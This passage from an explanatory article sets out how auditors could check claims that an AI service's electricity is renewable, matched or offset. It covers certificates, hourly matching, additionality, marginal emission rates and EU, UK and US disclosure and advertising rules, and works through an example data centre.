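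Amazon comes closest to claiming additionality, because its "100% matched" figure counts electricity from renewable projects "enabled by Amazon". Ernst & Young checked the formula for this figure in a separate review. But Amazon defines these projects by type of arrangement, such as a wind farm contract or a rooftop solar system, so an accountant can confirm that a wind farm meets the definition without checking whether it would have been built without Amazon. When the projects generate less than forecast, Amazon buys unbundled certificates to fill the gap.

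### Limited and reasonable assurance

For limited assurance, accountants mainly question staff, study how the company processes its data and look for figures that seem unusual. Deloitte also recalculated some of Microsoft's numbers and compared a selection with the underlying records. The accountants then state only that they are not aware of any material change that the figures need. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence for a positive opinion that the figures follow the criteria, so accountants usually test the company's controls and examine more bills and meter readings.

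ISSA 5000 is a new standard for the assurance of sustainability reports, written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are used in many countries. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) compares limited assurance to a review of financial accounts and reasonable assurance to a full audit. It also states that the standard takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first such period is 2027.

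One engagement can combine both levels of assurance, according to Finance Director Europe's *IAASB publishes new ISSA 5000 reports*. An auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance on a data centre's meter readings and limited assurance on estimates of its suppliers' emissions. The auditor can qualify a conclusion, reject the company's figures or decline to reach a conclusion.

An auditor giving reasonable rather than limited assurance would still not assess the counterfactual, because at both levels the auditor compares figures with criteria, and the scope 2 criteria do not include additionality. If a company added an additionality test to its criteria, the auditor would need evidence that the company had met it.

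### Fixing the claim and metering the electricity

Suppose the operator of the 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example runs an AI assistant there and advertises that "a solar farm offsets the assistant's emissions". The auditor and the operator first have to agree on what this means, because the advertisement does not specify a year or whether the emissions include training, chips and buildings. An auditor could test this version: "In 2025, our contract with a solar farm prevented at least as much carbon dioxide as the assistant's electricity use caused."

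The data centre's meter shows 876,000 megawatt-hours for the year. Metering is harder when an AI company rents space. S&P Global (2026) calculates that Microsoft's own data centres accounted for only about 43% of its electricity use, and Microsoft publishes site-by-site figures only for those. In shared buildings, Google counts electricity for its computers in scope 2 but electricity for cooling and lighting in scope 3. Where a building has no data on these overheads, Google uses an industry average. An AI service can therefore have zero scope 2 emissions even though nobody has matched the electricity that cools it.

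Some data centres also generate their own power. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies that buy AI services, reports that about 30% of planned American data-centre capacity would have on-site generation, mostly from gas. An auditor of these sites would need fuel records as well as grid meter readings.

### From a data centre to one AI service

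The auditor next has to work out how much of the electricity to attribute to the assistant. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated power is unreliable. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Google researchers Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead measured power across the company's AI chips, and they note that the consumption of one model of chip can vary by 60% in use. Idle machines still draw about 60% of their average power, so someone has to decide which service is responsible for the idle time.

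Suppose the assistant uses 60% of the electricity in the example data centre, another service uses 20%, and idle machines use the rest. The assistant's share is 525,600 megawatt-hours if the auditor leaves out the idle machines, but 657,000 if the two services divide the idle power in proportion to their use. Neither answer is wrong, but the operator should not choose a different rule for each advertisement. (For simplicity, the rest of the example assigns the whole data centre to the assistant.)

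Training adds a similar problem because a company trains a model once and then uses it for months or years. The usual solution is to divide the training emissions by all the tokens, or fragments of text, that the model will process in its lifetime. If training took 100,000 megawatt-hours, each million tokens would account for 10 kilowatt-hours of it over a lifetime of 10 trillion tokens, but only 2 kilowatt-hours over 50 trillion. No developer of a frontier model discloses the lifetime token total, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. In the framework's illustrative case, training accounts for 32% to 56% of a customer's footprint, depending on the token total assumed.

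The choice of emission rate can matter as much as the amount of electricity used. Schneider and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on one of Google's older chips would cause about 107 tonnes of emissions, including those from manufacturing the hardware. They used Google's market-based rate for 2023, 135 grams per kilowatt-hour. At the location-based rate of 366 grams, the same calculation gives about 247 tonnes.

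Developers treat most of the data behind such calculations as commercial secrets, including the energy per token, how heavily they load their chips and how many requests each chip handles at once. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* argues that this secrecy works against the developers. It cites a study of openly released models which found that outside benchmarks overstate the energy for answering requests by 4 to 20 times, because they miss the savings from running at scale. In the paper's example, a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI would report 13.4 tonnes of emissions if it estimated them from its spending, but 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes if the provider supplied figures per token.

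Cloud companies already allocate emissions to customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hired the environmental firm Apex to check its method, and Apex's *Independent Validation Opinion Declaration* gives limited assurance under the international standard ISO 14064-3. Apex allowed for errors of up to 5% in the data it sampled. It did not verify the company-wide emissions that AWS divides among its customers, so an error in that total would carry over into the customers' figures. The allocation itself can also be wrong. In July 2025, AWS corrected location-based figures that had been about 29% too high for customers in Frankfurt and 6% too high in Paris, before it released the version that Apex checked.

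The operator also has to allocate its certificates. If it ran two identical data centres and bought certificates for only one, it could report zero emissions for either, but not for both. An auditor who examined only the advertised assistant could miss that the operator had also counted the same certificates towards another product.

### Certificates, hours and places

To check the certificates, the auditor compares the operator's list with the registry's records. Each certificate should show the plant and the period of generation, and the registry should record its retirement on the operator's behalf. The auditor also reads the solar contract to confirm that it transfers the certificates. In the example, an auditor can give reasonable assurance that the operator has retired 876,000 certificates from the solar farm.

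A company can sign a contract with one plant and use certificates from another. Microsoft's criteria accept a purchase agreement if the certificates are "retained or replaced", which would allow a company to sign with a new wind farm, let somebody else have the farm's certificates and retire others instead. The auditor would then need to trace both sets. Otherwise the company could cite the new wind farm as evidence of additionality while the certificates behind its market-based figure came from an old dam.

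To check the location, an auditor needs a map of the grid. AWS's customer figures are stricter about location than Amazon's company-wide claim. According to AWS's methodology page, *Carbon emissions*, the company credits each clean-energy project against the emissions of data centres on the same grid, whereas Amazon's 100% figure can include projects on other grids. A customer could therefore see market-based emissions for an AWS service even though Amazon matches all its electricity with clean energy.

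For hourly matching, the auditor needs a year of hourly readings from the data centre and the solar farm. In the example, the readings would confirm the one-third match calculated earlier. *TAC Public Meeting December 2025 Paper 4* (2025), published by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, is a draft response to the proposed scope 2 rules by staff of a committee that advises the government on sustainability reporting. The staff urge the GHG Protocol to check with assurance firms that they can audit the hourly figures. They add that the British government's published emission rates are not currently detailed enough for the proposed rules. The staff had interviewed only one assurance firm, but the lack of detail in the emission rates does not depend on that firm's opinion.

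### Additionality and the change in emissions

The auditor next applies the additionality tests described earlier. Suppose no law required the solar farm, and the developer committed its money a month after the operator signed a 15-year contract. The farm passes the regulatory, timing and contract length tests. But the developer will not release its revenue forecast, and its bank will not say whether another buyer was ready to sign. The auditor can report the three passes but cannot conclude that the farm needed the contract.

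The auditor next estimates the emissions that the data centre causes. The earlier example used 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour for both the extra demand and the solar power. Here the auditor uses separate marginal rates, also invented, of 0.5 tonnes for the constant demand and 0.45 for the solar farm, whose midday power displaces slightly cleaner plants.

Emissions caused = 876,000 × 0.5 = 438,000 tonnes

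Emissions avoided, if the farm is fully additional = 876,000 × 0.45 = 394,200 tonnes

The difference is 43,800 tonnes. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, the contract avoids nothing and all 438,000 tonnes remain. The auditor therefore has to report a range of 43,800 to 438,000 tonnes, although the true figure is probably near one end because the farm either needed the contract or did not. (It could fall in between if the contract only brought construction forward.)

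Real marginal rates also vary more than these round numbers. *One number per hour is not enough* (Shi and Yan, 2026) modelled how fossil-fuel plants on PJM, the largest American grid, would have responded to an extra 100 megawatts of demand in each hour of 2025. In January the extra load would have caused 48,250 tonnes of emissions, but location-based accounting would have assigned it 25,780. The gap ranged from 47% to 59% of the emissions caused, depending on the month. It arises because nuclear, wind and solar plants lower the grid's average rate but seldom respond to extra demand. The model probably overstates the gap, because it ignores limits on power lines and has coal plants responding about twice as often as in PJM's own data.

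Location matters even more. Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, simulated the western American grid and found average marginal rates of about 0.09 tonnes per megawatt-hour in the Pacific Northwest and 0.71 in the inland mountain states. At those rates, the example data centre would cause about 79,000 tonnes a year in the first region and 622,000 in the second. The rates correctly predicted the effects of moving demand or adding clean plants more than 85% of the time, but Cote and Sun tested them on the same simulated grid. Both studies also leave out the build margin.

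If the farm is additional and each marginal rate in the example could be wrong by 20% in either direction, the net result could be anywhere from a saving of 122,640 tonnes to an increase of 210,240 tonnes. If both rates are wrong by the same proportion in the same direction, perhaps because the model overstates coal generation across the grid, the net increase stays between 35,040 and 52,560 tonnes. An auditor should therefore ask how the errors are related as well as how large they are.

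### Reporting each finding separately

The auditor should not combine the results into a single verdict, because the evidence for them differs so much in quality.

| Finding | Result | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 876,000 MWh | Meter readings and bills | Operator or landlord |
| Assistant's share | All of it, by assumption | Records of chip and server use | AI developer or cloud company |
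| Certificates retired | 876,000 | Registry records and contracts | Registry and operator |
| Consumption matched by the hour | 292,000 MWh (33%) | Hourly readings at both sites | Operator and solar farm |
| Location-based emissions | 350,400 tonnes | Average grid emission rate | Usually public |
| Market-based emissions | 0 tonnes | Certificates, under the present rules | Registry and operator |
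| Emissions caused by the demand | About 438,000 tonnes | Model of the grid | Grid operators and modellers |
| Emissions avoided by the contract | 0 to 394,200 tonnes | Forecasts, loan terms and rival offers | Developer and lenders |
| Net change | 43,800 to 438,000 tonnes | The two rows above | Nobody |

An auditor could give reasonable assurance on the electricity and the certificates. For the last two rows, the auditor could confirm the arithmetic and the sources of the assumptions, but would have to state that the result depends on an event nobody can observe. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes model reports with space for such "inherent limitations".

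The estimate of emissions caused also needs its own row because customers' marginal footprints can add up to far more than the grid emits, as in Avila and colleagues' example. In Cote and Sun's simulation, these footprints totalled 419 million tonnes, while the power stations emitted 126 million.

The GHG Protocol has proposed that companies publish several separate statements instead of one inventory, and expects to consult on a draft standard in the second quarter of 2027. An AI company could then report zero market-based emissions beside an estimate of how much its purchases had changed emissions. Readers could also see more easily which of the two figures an auditor had checked.

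### What disclosure rules add

The GHG Protocol's rules underpin climate disclosure laws in the EU, Britain and California, according to the law firm Linklaters. Those laws mainly concern whole companies, so an auditor of an AI service has to look elsewhere for more detailed records.

The EU's data-centre reporting scheme, set up under its 2023 energy efficiency directive, covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Operators send a European database their annual totals for electricity use, water use, and renewable energy obtained through guarantees of origin, purchase agreements and on-site generation. An auditor could compare these reports with the operator's own accounts, but the public sees only combined totals for groups of data centres. The reports do not divide electricity use among AI models.

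The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If they do not know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing used. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. Providers of free, openly licensed models are exempt unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. Regulators could use the Act to obtain the megawatt-hours missing from Meta's model cards, but it does not require certificates or evidence of additionality.

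The Software Carbon Intensity standard, written by the industry's Green Software Foundation and adopted internationally as ISO/IEC 21031 in 2024, offers a figure that purchases cannot lower:

Software carbon intensity = (E × I + M) / R

E is the electricity the software uses, I is the emission rate of the local grid, M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is a unit of use, such as a prompt. The standard excludes carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates. If the example data centre answered a trillion prompts a year, its score would be 0.35 grams per prompt before counting hardware emissions, whether or not the operator bought certificates. A company can lower the score by making its software more efficient or moving it to a cleaner grid, but not by funding a solar farm that exists only because of its contract.

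### "Matched", "carbon-free" and "offset"

The audit best supports the word "matched". The operator can truthfully say that it bought renewable certificates equal to the assistant's annual electricity use. It should include the word "annual", because the match is only 33% when measured hourly.

The claim "carbon-free" fails if readers take it to describe the power the assistant used, because the assistant used two thirds of that power when the solar farm was not generating. Current rules still allow the company to report zero emissions under the market-based method.

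The offset claim fails even on the operator's most favourable assumption, that the solar farm is fully additional, because the farm avoids only 90% of the emissions that the data centre causes. To cover the rest, the operator would need another 97,333 megawatt-hours of additional solar power, or 43,800 sound carbon credits. If the farm was not additional, the solar contract offset nothing.

Companies and their critics already argue about such wording. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the campaign group Kairos Fellowship had accused Google of obscuring its real emissions by announcing a 12% fall in emissions from data-centre energy. The group objected that the figure was market-based. Google's 2025 schedule gives both market-based and location-based figures, but people who see only an announcement or advertisement will not know that the location-based figure exists.

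A 2024 EU directive, which member states were due to apply from 27 September 2026, bans companies from telling consumers that offsetting gives a product a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact. Services count as products, so an operator could not advertise the assistant as "carbon neutral" on the basis of carbon credits, whatever their quality. It could still say that it contributes to a forest project, provided the statement is not misleading.

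The directive also bans vague claims such as "climate-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Its preamble gives "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" as an example of a specific claim, so "matched" should be exempt from that ban if the advertisement explains the term. The directive does not specify whether using renewable energy certificates counts as offsetting, so national authorities and courts may have to decide that for "carbon-free" AI. Claims about future performance, such as a promise of net zero by 2030, need a detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly. The rules protect consumers, so a claim made only to corporate customers falls under other law.

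In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority expects companies to have evidence for environmental claims and not to leave out important information. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. An advertisement for "carbon-free" AI could be risky if it did not mention annual matching.

American guidance is more permissive. The Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides of 2012 allow a company to claim that it uses renewable energy if it matches fossil-fuelled electricity with certificates. Under the guides, sellers of carbon offsets should measure reductions by reliable methods and not sell the same reduction twice. Selling a reduction that the law already required counts as deceptive, which is the regulatory test of additionality. California goes further by requiring companies that call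 themselves or their products carbon neutral to publish how they reached that conclusion and whether an independent party verified it. Under the federal guides, the example operator could advertise renewable electricity based on its certificates alone, even if the developer would have built the solar farm anyway.
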